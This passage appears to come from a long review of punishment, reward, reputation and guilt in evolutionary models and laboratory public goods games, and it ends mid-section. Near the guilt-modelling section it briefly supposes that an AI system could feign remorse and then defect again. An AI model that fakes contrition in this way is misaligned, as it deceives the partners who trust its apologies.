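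The result also depends on who can punish whom. In this model only contributors punish, and they fine defectors and, in some variants, loners or cooperators who don't punish. Experiments with people have found that defectors sometimes punish cooperators too. García and Traulsen list the 24 strategies that are possible when a player can contribute, defect or stay out, and can separately decide whether to fine contributors, defectors and loners. Rand and Nowak studied this full set in 2011. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, they found that punishment no longer increased cooperation and that selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of cooperators.

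García and Traulsen found that cooperation collapses only if players can fine loners. A loner among defectors normally does better than they do, which lets the population escape from defection. But if each of four defectors pays 1 to fine the loner 1, the loner's payoff drops from 1 to −3 and each defector's drops to −1, so nobody gains by copying the loner. When loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and under strong selection there is as much cooperation as in the original model. Anyone who builds agents that can fine others should therefore check whether they can fine those who decline to join. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) modelled all possible strategies and found that coordinated punishment could still emerge, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited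 its stability.

### Reputation

Punishers can recover their costs if others treat them better for having punished. In the five-player game, an extra contribution from someone else is worth 0.6 to the punisher and imposing a fine costs 0.3, so a punisher gains overall if their reputation leads even one would-be defector to contribute. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak modelled this in *Reward and punishment* (2001). Punishment and reward could each lead to cooperation only when reputation was included, and punishment was considerably more effective.

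This requires people to know who has punished and to respond favourably. *Potential influence of decision time on punishment behavior and its evaluation* describes the evidence as conflicting. In some experiments, people trusted punishers more or preferred them as partners. In another, people chose punishers less often to receive rewards, and in a public goods game, punishing did not improve anyone's standing. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* found that people thought less of punishers whatever the free rider's motive.

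When players know each other's reputations, they can also refuse to help defectors, which lowers their own payoff less than fining them does. In the model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak described in the previous section, populations usually did better by refusing help than by imposing fines. The model covers every rule for judging players by what they do and by the reputation of the person they do it to, and it allows for errors in these judgements.

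But withholding help based on reputation also has a free-rider problem. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* points out that judging others takes time and effort, so players who leave this to others can displace those who do it. Players may also stop agreeing about what counts as bad behaviour. García and Traulsen compared a model in which everyone uses the same fixed norm with one in which the norms evolve too. In the second model, players who behaved alike got the same payoffs even when their norms differed, so the norms drifted and cooperation collapsed. The advantage of withholding help over fining therefore depends on players sharing a way to judge who has behaved badly.

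### Paying an institution in advance

Pool punishment makes second-order free riders easy to find because anyone can check who has paid the levy that funds the institution. The institution can then fine members who contribute to the public good but don't pay the levy. Under peer punishment, when nobody defects, cooperators who wouldn't punish look just like those who would.

Pool punishment has to fine second-order free riders, the cooperators who don't pay the levy, because the levy is due even when there are no defectors. Once defection disappears, peer punishers earn as much as cooperators who don't punish, while pool punishers still earn less by the amount of the levy. In *Sanctions as honest signals*, Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) found that advance payments can be crucial to the evolution of pool punishment because they can signal to potential defectors, before they decide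 what to do, that punishment is coming. Without this signal, pool punishment was stable only if it covered second-order free riders and could evolve only if players were free to stay out. In an experiment by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), reported in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, most people chose pool over peer punishment when second-order free riders were punished too.

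Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, modelled the punishment pool as a public resource and found that altruistic punishment could evolve without any other mechanism favouring cooperation.

### Punishing among neighbours

In the models so far, any player could meet any other. If players interact with and copy only their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and mostly benefit one another. In *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, cooperation without punishment held at 56 per cent when the dilemma was mild and vanished when it was more severe. Punishers in a cluster need to punish, and so lose payoff, only at its edge, where they meet defectors.

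Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, tested whether punishers do better by adjusting their fines to their surroundings. Players on a square grid belonged to five overlapping groups of five. The population contained cooperators, defectors, punishers who always imposed the same fine, and norm-responsive punishers who doubled both the fine and its cost to themselves in any group where at least half the members contributed. With contributions multiplied by 2.5 and a basic punishment cost of 0.4, norm-responsive punishers quickly grew to about 80 per cent of the population once the basic fine reached about 0.46, and drove out most defectors. They spent less on punishment in groups full of defectors, where a fine was unlikely to change much, and more along the edges of cooperative clusters.

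Lee and colleagues present this as a saving of about 15 per cent in the necessary fine compared with uniform punishment. Their simulations mainly compare the rule with its reverse, in which punishers double their fines where most players defect. Punishers who followed the reverse rule did badly and often left the punishing to those who imposed uniform fines. The saving applies only to the basic fine. At the threshold, norm-responsive punishers in cooperative groups spend 0.8 to impose a fine of 0.92. The norm-responsive rule also failed when contributions were multiplied by 2.5 and the basic cost of punishing rose above about 0.7. None of the strategies punished cooperators.

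### Rewarders in place of punishers

Replacing the punishers in the five-player model with rewarders reverses how costs depend on the number of contributors. Suppose each rewarder contributes and then pays 0.3 to give 1 to each other contributor in the group. A rewarder then earns 0.3 less than a plain cooperator for each contributor it rewards, whereas a punisher earns 0.3 less for each defector it fines.

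| | Punishers | Rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| Share needed to earn more than defectors, with no plain cooperators | 31% | 14% |
| Shortfall against a plain cooperator when the rest of the group defects | 1.2 | 0 |
| Shortfall against a plain cooperator when the rest of the group contributes | 0 | 1.2 |

Rewarding is easier to start than punishing because a lone rewarder among defectors has nobody to reward and so loses nothing by rewarding. It still gives up its contribution, so it earns less than a defector until rewarders are common enough to meet each other. Once everyone contributes, each rewarder gives up 1.2 in payoff per round to reward others. Plain cooperators receive the same rewards without giving any, so they spread. As the rewards disappear, contributing is no longer worthwhile and defectors return. Selection removes rewarders from a fully cooperative population, whereas punishers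 in such a population decline only by drift.

Rewarders can avoid this by rewarding only those who also reward, which turns the rewards into direct or indirect reciprocity. Hauert and colleagues mention models of this kind, in which players meet in pairs after the public goods game and help those who contributed. In these models, cooperation can remain stable once established, but how it becomes established is again an open question.

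### Agents that fine themselves

If defectors punish themselves, other agents don't have to give up any of their own payoff to do it. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models guilt as a payoff that a simulated agent gives up after defecting. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, using six strategies. Agents using two of these felt no guilt and either always cooperated or always defected. Agents using the other four began by defecting and could then feel guilty. These four strategies differed in whether the agent switched to cooperation after feeling guilty, and in whether it felt guilt regardless of its partner or only if the partner also showed guilt for defecting. Checking the partner's guilt further reduced the agent's payoff.

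The most successful guilty strategy checks its partner and then cooperates. Agents that reform without checking fare badly against an unrepentant defector, because they pay for their first defection and then let the partner exploit them in every later round. With ten rounds, a benefit of 2 from cooperation and a cost of 1, let g be the cost of guilt and s the cost of checking. Agents that check and reform are more likely to replace each type of defector than the reverse if

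- g + 11s < 9, against defectors who feel no guilt, and
- g > 1 + s/9, against defectors who feel guilt but never reform.

If checking doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, the guilt penalty must be between 1 and 9. If the penalty is smaller than the payoff lost by cooperating, guilty defectors do better to keep defecting, and if it is too large, the first round's penalty outweighs the gains from later cooperation.

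Meeting both conditions doesn't make the strategy stable in a population where everyone can meet. If checking reduces an agent's payoff at all, agents that reform without checking do better and spread, and unrepentant defectors then exploit them. Plain cooperators also spread and are then exploited when guilt and checking together reduce payoff by more than 1, because they avoid the initial defection and its penalty but have no defence against defectors. In these populations the strategy was most common when checking reduced payoff only slightly and guilt reduced it about as much as cooperating did.

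Guilt with checking did much better when agents interacted only with neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with a benefit of 2, it dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8 as long as checking cost no more than 0.1. In networks with a few highly connected agents, even guilt without checking became common when the benefit was 4, because clusters protected those agents from defectors.

Cimpeanu and colleagues left out accidental defections. They also began every simulation with equal numbers of all six strategies, so the results concern whether guilt can spread, not how it might first arise. The agents could not fake guilt. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the study, points out that a present-day chatbot loses essentially nothing by saying sorry. An AI system could pretend to feel remorse and then defect again, unless its partner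 could verify that it had really taken a loss.

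## Laboratory experiments with people: punishment against reward

In evolutionary models, a strategy spreads if it earns a higher payoff than the alternatives. In laboratory experiments, people choose how to play the same games for real money. Researchers measure both how much people cooperate and how much they earn after paying for any fines or rewards. Punishment can raise cooperation while lowering everyone's earnings.

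### Short games

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game without punishment and ten with it. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members after every round. Contributions fell when players could not punish and rose in both kinds of group when they could, coming close to the maximum where the members stayed the same. Fehr and Gächter report that people punished free riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought them no material benefit, and that the further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player.

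Their next experiment, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), made sure that nobody could profit from getting a free rider to contribute more. Groups of four changed every round so that no two players met twice. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. Contributions again fell over six rounds without punishment and rose over six rounds with it. However, Roberts points out that punishment lowered the payoffs of both individuals and groups.

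In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) reviewed eight earlier experiments and found that punishment had lowered average earnings in four, made no significant difference in three and raised earnings in one.

In an experiment of six or ten rounds, a group has little time to recover the losses from fines. If the experimenter multiplies contributions by 1.6, each extra token contributed makes the group 0.6 tokens richer. Each token spent on a fine with a leverage of 3 makes the group 4 tokens poorer, because the punisher loses one token and the target loses three. To break even, the group therefore needs almost seven extra tokens of contributions for every token spent on fines.

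### Fifty rounds instead of ten

*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton studied punishment over longer games. They put 207 people into fixed groups of three and told them whether they would play ten rounds or fifty. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid half a token to each member of the group. In some groups, players could also spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

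The table shows how the option to punish changed the average player's results, in tokens per round. Yong gives the first and last rows, and the other two follow from the rules of the game.

| | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Value of the extra contribution | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Lost through punishment | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Change in earnings | −4.7 | +3.0 |

Cooperation increased more in the long game, and players punished much less. Roberts reports that contributions in the long game rose from 7.2 tokens to 16.8 and earnings from 23.6 to 26.6, while the average player spent 0.46 tokens a round on fines. The losses in the ten-round game imply that players there spent about 1.6 tokens a round.

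The benefits of early fines took time to appear, but that explains only part of the long game's higher earnings. Players who knew they had fifty rounds contributed more, punished less and earned more in their first ten than players in the short game. Yong reports that earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round because people tried free riding or punished others without fear of the consequences.

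Roberts concludes that punishing was in the punisher's own interest, at least at the average level of spending. But the results are averages over everyone in the group, so they don't show whether the people who punished earned as much as those who left punishing to others.

### Rewards that move money and rewards that make it

Early experiments with rewards were discouraging. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* cites Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), who found that rewards raised contributions to a public good only temporarily. Dreber and colleagues count that experiment among the four in which punishment lowered earnings. Vyrastekova and van Soest found that rewards worked only if the recipient gained more than the giver paid, and not if they just transferred cash from one player to another.

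One-to-one transfers also leave a group's total earnings unchanged, while rewards with a higher leverage increase them. If each member of a group of four pays 4 tokens to reward each of the other three at a leverage of 3, each player pays 12 tokens and receives 36, a gain of 24. This is twice the most each player could gain from the public good in the standard game, where full contribution by everyone raises each player's earnings from 20 to 32.

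In both of the early experiments, players learned whether someone had rewarded them but not who. They couldn't return the favour, so they had little reason to give. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, let players recognise each other from round to round. The 192 players played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units each and a multiplication factor of 1.6, and nobody knew when the game would end. After each round, some groups could punish, some could reward, some could do either, and a control group could do neither.

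Contributions fell in the control groups and stayed high in all the others. Rewards sustained cooperation as well as punishment did, and offering both was no better than offering one. Groups with either or both options also earned more than the control groups in the second half of the game, so punishment was again profitable over fifty rounds. But the groups that could reward earned significantly more than those that could only punish.

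The difference in earnings arose because rewards gave their recipients more than they cost the givers, not because rewards were better at getting people to contribute. With the rewards in the example above, members of a group that contributed nothing to the public good but rewarded everyone fully would earn 44 tokens each, while members of a group with only punishment could earn at most 32. When Rand and colleagues measured earnings as a share of the maximum possible under each set of rules, they found no significant difference between reward and punishment. The extra income is still a good reason to use such rewards where they exist, but it is no reason to expect the same benefit from one-to-one transfers.

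Each treatment had only ten or eleven groups, so the failure to find a difference is also fairly weak evidence that reward and punishment are equally effective. The experiment also doesn't show why its rewards worked when earlier ones hadn't. Rand and colleagues credit repeated play between people who could identify each other, but Vyrastekova and van Soest had already found that wealth-creating rewards worked better than cash transfers.

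In the groups with both options, members rewarded more and punished less over time. Groups more willing to reward high contributors contributed more and earned more. Groups more willing to punish low contributors did not contribute more, and they earned somewhat less, though the earnings result fell just short of statistical significance. Rand and colleagues did not assign groups to reward or punish more, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

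Adding punishment to rewards may help more when outsiders administer both. In *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested third-party sanctions with 280 students in a public goods game and found that reward and punishment together greatly increased cooperation.

### "Winners don't punish"

Dreber and colleagues tested punishment between paired players. Their 104 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one, and then moved on to new partners. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In some sessions players had a third choice, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

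| | Benefit 2, no punishment | Benefit 2, punishment | Benefit 3, no punishment | Benefit 3, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves | 21.2% | 52.4% | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Punishing moves | – | 7.6% | – | 5.8% |
| Implied average payoff per move | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The option to punish more than doubled cooperation when the benefit was 2 and raised it by two fifths when the benefit was 3, but made no significant difference to average earnings. The last row of the table, calculated from the shares of moves and their payoffs, shows how punishment offset the gains from cooperation. A punishing move reduces the pair's combined earnings by 5 units. With a benefit of 2, a cooperative move adds only 1 unit, so each punishment cancelled the gains from five cooperative moves.

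Players who punished more earned less. With a benefit of 2, none of the five highest earners ever punished. The top earners usually answered defection with defection, much like tit-for-tat, while low earners tended to answer it with punishment. Punishment seldom restored cooperation, and it sometimes started a round of mutual punishment that left both players far behind the others in earnings.

Roberts objects that this result follows from the set-up, because players in a pair can already retaliate by defecting, so a separate option to punish is useful only in larger groups. He also objects that players had to punish instead of cooperating or defecting, whereas in most experiments they first decide whether to contribute and then whether to punish.

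The second point makes punishment much more expensive. Someone who punished paid 1 unit and gave up the 1 unit they could have gained by defecting, so they ended up 2 units worse off than if they had defected. Their partner lost 4 units, which is 3 more than defecting would have taken. Compared with defecting, the leverage was therefore 3/2, or 1.5, rather than 4. Dreber and colleagues count this forgone opportunity among the advantages of their design.

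Roberts is right that the experiment is weak evidence about groups. His claim that pairs can readily achieve full cooperation without punishment fits the data less well, since players without the option to punish cooperated in only 21 or 43 per cent of their moves. Punishment changed behaviour in pairs, but its losses were about as large as its gains. The low earnings of punishers also don't show that everyone would have done well if nobody had punished. Players changed partners often, so those who never punished may have profited because punishers had made the others more cautious, which would make the winners partly second-order free riders.

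### Disapproval without a fine

If people dislike being told off, expressing disapproval might sustain cooperation as punishment does, but without reducing anyone's earnings. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, tested this over 40 rounds with 224 students in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 lab dollars a round, and the multiplication factor was 1.6. In one treatment, players could send each other points that expressed disapproval and had no effect on earnings. In another, each dollar spent on punishment cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent, so it removed more from players who had earned more. A dollar would take 4.4 dollars from a lone free rider with 44 and 2.4 from one of the contributors with 24.

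For the first seven rounds, disapproval raised contributions about as fast as fines did, but then its effect faded. In the last seven rounds, groups that could only express disapproval contributed about 33 dollars less, out of a possible 80, than groups with fines, and no more than groups with neither option. Sparks and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people respond to disapproval because it is usually a warning of real consequences, and learn to ignore it when none follow.

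Groups with fines took much longer to catch up in earnings. In the first seven rounds, they earned about 14 dollars a round less than groups with neither option. In the last seven of the forty rounds, they earned about 6 dollars a round more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their extra contributions in those last rounds were worth about 19 dollars a round to the group, so punishment still cost the group about 13 dollars a round, compared with 22 at the start.

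In a further control treatment, players gave disapproval ratings that nobody else saw, yet contributions started high and stayed high, which didn't fit the other results. Only the first few groups showed this effect, and Sparks and colleagues suspect it was a statistical fluke.

The effects of other kinds of message may last longer. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple appeal to players' goodwill could achieve high cooperation over many rounds without punishment. Unlike the disapproval points, which only rated what players had already done, the appeal asked them to cooperate.

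### Letting people choose the rules

In the experiments above, the researchers decided whether players could punish. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose each round between a community with sanctions and one without. Most avoided sanctions at first, but nearly all eventually moved to the community that had them, where contributions were high. People can end up choosing punishment without liking it, if they can see that the alternative is a group of free riders.

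The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues shows how expensive an institution can be even when people choose it freely. Most people preferred pool to peer punishment once second-order free riders were fined too. Groups of five played 25 rounds of the decisive game. Each player could take a safe €0.40 or join a public goods game, where a contribution of €0.50 was multiplied by 3.1. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to fine one free rider €1. A pool punisher paid €0.50 before seeing what anyone had done, and each free rider then lost €1 for every player who had paid.

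From round 11, players who contributed but didn't punish faced the same fines as free riders. A player in a group with four pool punishers would then save €0.50 by not paying for the pool but lose €4 in fines, and almost everybody paid. Over the last ten rounds, a majority chose pool punishment 87.5 per cent of the time, and three or more players never used peer punishment in the same round.

Each player earns €1.05 a round if everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone also pays for the pool. When pool punishment was the only kind available, fining second-order free riders reduced defection and cut average earnings by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues made the institution inefficient to test whether people preferred stability to higher earnings. They note that a cheaper design, such as fining only the worst offender, could have avoided much of the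 loss. The experiment shows that players can keep each other paying for an institution even when they would all earn more by abandoning it together.

The freedom to leave may also change whether punishment or reward has the stronger effect on cooperation. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) found that punishment by itself had a stronger effect than rewards, but that rewards had a stronger effect when participation was voluntary. They suggest that combining rewards with the option to leave leads people to expect better behaviour from those who stay.

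### 360 versions of the game

The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can at least estimate the average effect. Sparks and colleagues cite one by Balliet and others, in which punishment raised cooperation in repeated groups by 0.92 standard deviations. This is a large effect on cooperation, but it doesn't measure earnings.

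Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward each other and some could see what others earned. The leverage of fines ran from 1 to 4 and that of rewards from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers sampled 360 conditions in matched pairs, with and without punishment, and recruited 7,100 people online. They used 320 of the conditions to look for patterns and kept the other 40, each run 8 to 12 times, to test their predictions.

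Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but it lowered earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully, without fines or rewards, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the test games, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and just short of statistically significant.

The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. Among the first 320 conditions, which the researchers grouped into clusters of similar games, punishment cut earnings by 44 per cent in the worst cluster and raised them by 43 per cent in the best. In the test games, where repetition made the estimates more reliable, the effect ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 29 per cent gain. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, published in *Science* in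 April 2026, gives the wider range as its headline result.

Alsobay and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict how well a group would do with punishment, given the rules of its game and how well a similar group had done without it. The best model explained about half the variation in the 20 test settings. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 other people to make the same predictions. Each group's average forecast was hardly better than guessing the same middling result every time, and no individual beat the model. But with only 20 settings to predict, the model's lead over the academics' average forecast was not quite statistically significant.

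To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse its predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on earnings when players can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Players can communicate | 60% | Raises them |
| Contributing is the default | 18% | Raises them if players can contribute any amount, lowers them if it is all or nothing |
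| More rounds | 11.5% | Raises them only if players can communicate |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Raises them |
| Higher leverage of fines | Close to zero | No reliable effect |

Communication mattered about three times as much as anything else. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what they expect of each other and coordinate their fines, so they don't punish one free rider too much and another too little. Letting players see each other's earnings weakened the benefit of a longer game, possibly because contributors became discouraged when they saw free riders earning more, or because players could identify and punish those who had fined them.

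The finding about length fits poorly with the results of Sparks and colleagues, whose groups sat in silence and still overcame their early losses. Those groups played 40 rounds, however, and the longest games here had 30. Punishment also had less room to raise contributions here, because players without it already contributed 73 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the fifty-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, notes the large gap between such games and real settings and advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting they care about.

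The result for leverage is the most surprising, because leverage is the first thing a designer of fines would think of adjusting. Roberts describes an experiment in which cooperation rose when players could pay 1 to take 3, but not when they paid 1 to take 1, 3 to take 3 or 3 to take 1. Alsobay and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Leverage may matter less than the setting in which people punish, or the model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first set of games that did not hold in the second. Their fines always took at least as much as they cost, so the result doesn't cover punishment that costs the punisher more than the target.

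## Why people punish, and when they punish the wrong person

People in the laboratory often pay to fine others, even strangers they will never meet again, when they cannot hope to earn the money back. Anger is part of the reason. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) cites work by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock in which anger over one matter predicted how harshly people punished in an unrelated one. People may also enjoy punishing. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* (Levy, 2022), brain areas involved in anticipating a reward are active when people plan to punish someone who has exploited others.

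### Unfair offers and uninvolved punishers

The ultimatum game measures how much people will give up to punish unfair treatment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, collected results from several countries and found that 71 per cent of offers gave the second player between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. Fewer than 4 per cent of offers were below 20 per cent, and players often rejected low offers. Most offers were still close to half in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income.

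Rejecting an offer is a form of costly punishment. A player who rejects 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 from the proposer, a leverage of 4. Rejecting 40 has a leverage of only 1.5. The high rejection rate for low offers may therefore reflect both their greater unfairness and the smaller sacrifice needed to punish them.

People also punish when they haven't been harmed themselves. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher gave one player 100 units to share with another, and gave an observer 50 units that they could spend on punishing the first player. About 60 per cent of observers punished players who shared less than half. When observers watched a prisoner's dilemma instead, 46 per cent punished a player who defected against a cooperator, but only 21 per cent punished when both players defected. Observers imposed smaller fines than victims did. When only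 an observer could punish, players still earned more by keeping more than half.

Some of these observers may have cared more about the victim than about the offender. Lotz and colleagues (2011) let observers compensate the victim, punish the offender, or do both. About 40 per cent did both, 32 per cent only compensated and 6 per cent only punished. An experiment that offers no way to help the victim can therefore make people look more punitive than they are.

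### Disliking having less and disliking having more

Fehr and Schmidt explain such choices by assuming that some people care about how their payoff compares with everyone else's. In a group of n players, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over all the other players. The α term measures how much the player dislikes having less than others, and the β term how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least 0 but below 1. At a β of 1, somebody in a pair would throw money away just to reduce their own lead.

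A dislike of having less than others is enough to make someone pay to punish. Suppose one player has 24 tokens and another has 44. The first player has an α of 1 and a β of 0, and fines have a leverage of 3.

| Spent on fines | Punisher's tokens | Target's tokens | Gap | Punisher's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 44 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 38 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The punisher prefers this result despite giving up 10 tokens and getting none back. A player who is behind in a pair will pay for a fine if its leverage exceeds (1 + α)/α. This threshold is 3 for an α of 0.5, 2 for an α of 1 and 1.25 for an α of 4. Players with these values of α would reject ultimatum offers below 25, 33 and 44 per cent of the total, respectively. To fit the results of ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10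 per cent 4.

Punishing is less attractive in a group. In the four-player public goods game used earlier, a free rider ends with 44 tokens and the three contributors with 24 each. If only one contributor punishes, at a leverage of 3, the gaps between that contributor and the other players add up to the same total as before, as they do in Hetzer and Sornette's evolutionary model. But the punisher is poorer, so nobody would punish alone, however large their α.

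If all three contributors spend 2.5 tokens on the fine, all four players end with 21.5. A contributor with an α of 1 and a β of 0 would still rather leave the fine to the other two, because having 24 tokens while the free rider has 29 gives a utility of 22.3, compared with 21.5 for paying. With a β of 0.6, the contributor also dislikes having 2.5 tokens more than each of the two who paid. This lowers the utility of not paying to 21.3, so paying becomes the better choice. Disliking having more than others can therefore stop people from becoming second-order free riders. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a few players with suitable values of α and β can keep even selfish players contributing, although the same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

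In the model, people care only about who ends up with what. Fehr and Schmidt accept that people also care whether someone meant to harm them, but leave intentions out to keep the mathematics manageable. The model also implies that nobody will pay for a fine with a leverage of 1, which lowers both players' payoffs equally and so leaves the gap between them unchanged. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that contradicts this. Cooperators punished defectors almost as often at a leverage of 1 as when fines took more than they cost, so these cooperators must have wanted something other than equality.

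### Desert and deterrence

People who punish may want to deter the next offence, or to give the offender what they think he or she deserves. Carlsmith and colleagues separated these motives by varying facts that matter to only one of them. Deterrence requires harsher punishment for offences that are hard to detect. If free riding gains a player 12 tokens and others notice it only one time in three, the fine must exceed 36 tokens to make free riding unprofitable. Deterrence also calls for harsher punishment when more people will hear about the punishment. Neither fact changes what an offender deserves, which depends on how serious the offence was and why the person committed it.

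In the first of three studies, 336 Princeton students read about a crime and recommended a punishment. Some read about a more serious crime, such as dumping toxic waste instead of embezzling, or about a worse motive, such as embezzling to pay gambling debts instead of to help underpaid workers. These changes raised the average recommendation from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, or from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. Whether the crime was hard to detect or likely to attract publicity made no difference. Seriousness and motive affected the sentence only through how serious the students judged the crime to be and how much moral outrage they felt.

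The second study confirmed that students had noticed the facts about detection and publicity but had not used them. Researchers then asked 96 of the students to choose a sentence again, once to match what the offender deserved and once to deter crime. Their desert sentences averaged 3.7, almost the same as their original 3.8. Their deterrence sentences averaged 4.8, but the students raised sentences for every crime, not specifically for those that were hard to detect.

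In the third study, students said they supported both principles and gave more resources to preventing future crimes than to catching the offender. But even the amount they gave to prevention depended on how immoral the offender's motive was, not on how hard the crime was to detect. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that an offender's likelihood of committing similar crimes had no effect on sentences either. Carlsmith's *On Justifying Punishment* (2008) found, in two studies with nationally representative samples, that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Carlsmith told Science News, in *Why people punish*, that people don't seem to know why they punish.

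These studies asked about prison sentences for imaginary criminals, so participants gave up nothing to punish. People who must spend their own money to fine someone may think more about the consequences. But the findings help with a problem from the theory of repeated games, where a calculating player has no reason, once the offence is over, to carry out a threat that would leave them worse off. Someone who punishes because the offender deserves it will carry out the threat anyway, and a potential offender who knows this has reason to behave. However, fines based on what offenders deserve are too small to deter offences that usually go unnoticed.

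### Strong reciprocity and its critics

Strong reciprocity is a disposition to cooperate and to punish defectors even when neither will ever benefit the person doing it. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes it from retaliation in repeated games, where people punish because they expect to gain later. The main evidence that people have this disposition is that they fine strangers and reject ultimatum offers. It is less clear that cooperating and punishing come from a single disposition. Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2012 that one kind of strongly reciprocal behavior did not predict another in the same person.

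Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?*, argues that costly punishment between peers is rare outside the laboratory. Experiments show that people will pay to fine others when they have the option, but not that such fines keep real communities cooperating. Some defenders of strong reciprocity reply that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, so punishment should be rare. Critics object that this lets defenders count both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence for their theory.

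Anthropologists have a better reply, because they have seen people punish at some risk to themselves. Among the Turkana, East African herders without a central authority, the community discusses whether someone was a coward in combat, and members of the offender's age group then carry out a beating. The Walbiri of Australia appoint someone to punish an offender and others to protect the punisher from retaliation. Among the Aranda, also in Australia, an offender's relatives may kill in revenge. But the Turkana and Walbiri punish after a collective decision, which looks more like an institution than like the fines that players in experiments impose on their own initiative. These examples therefore support third-party punishment better than they answer Guala's point about peers.

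Cross-cultural experiments suggest that willingness to punish is widespread but varies in strength. In *Costly Punishment across Human Societies*, Henrich and colleagues (2006) let observers in 15 populations punish someone who shared too little. In every population, observers punished less often as the amount shared approached half. How much they would pay to punish varied greatly across populations, and those that punished more were also more generous. Marlowe and Berbesque found more third-party punishment in large, complex societies than in small ones, which counts against the view that small groups depend on it most.

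There is also some evidence that behaviour in these games reflects behaviour outside them. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian shrimpers who cut holes in their fishing buckets so that young shrimp could escape. Those who contributed more in a public goods game cut larger holes. This supports the cooperative half of strong reciprocity but doesn't test the punishing half.

### Punishing to get ahead

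A fine with a leverage of 3 also gains the punisher 2 tokens relative to the target, so people can use fines to compete. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, had 80 people play five rounds of a public goods game without fines and five with them. Players could see everyone's earnings so far. At the end they received fixed prizes according to their rank, with a much larger prize for first place.

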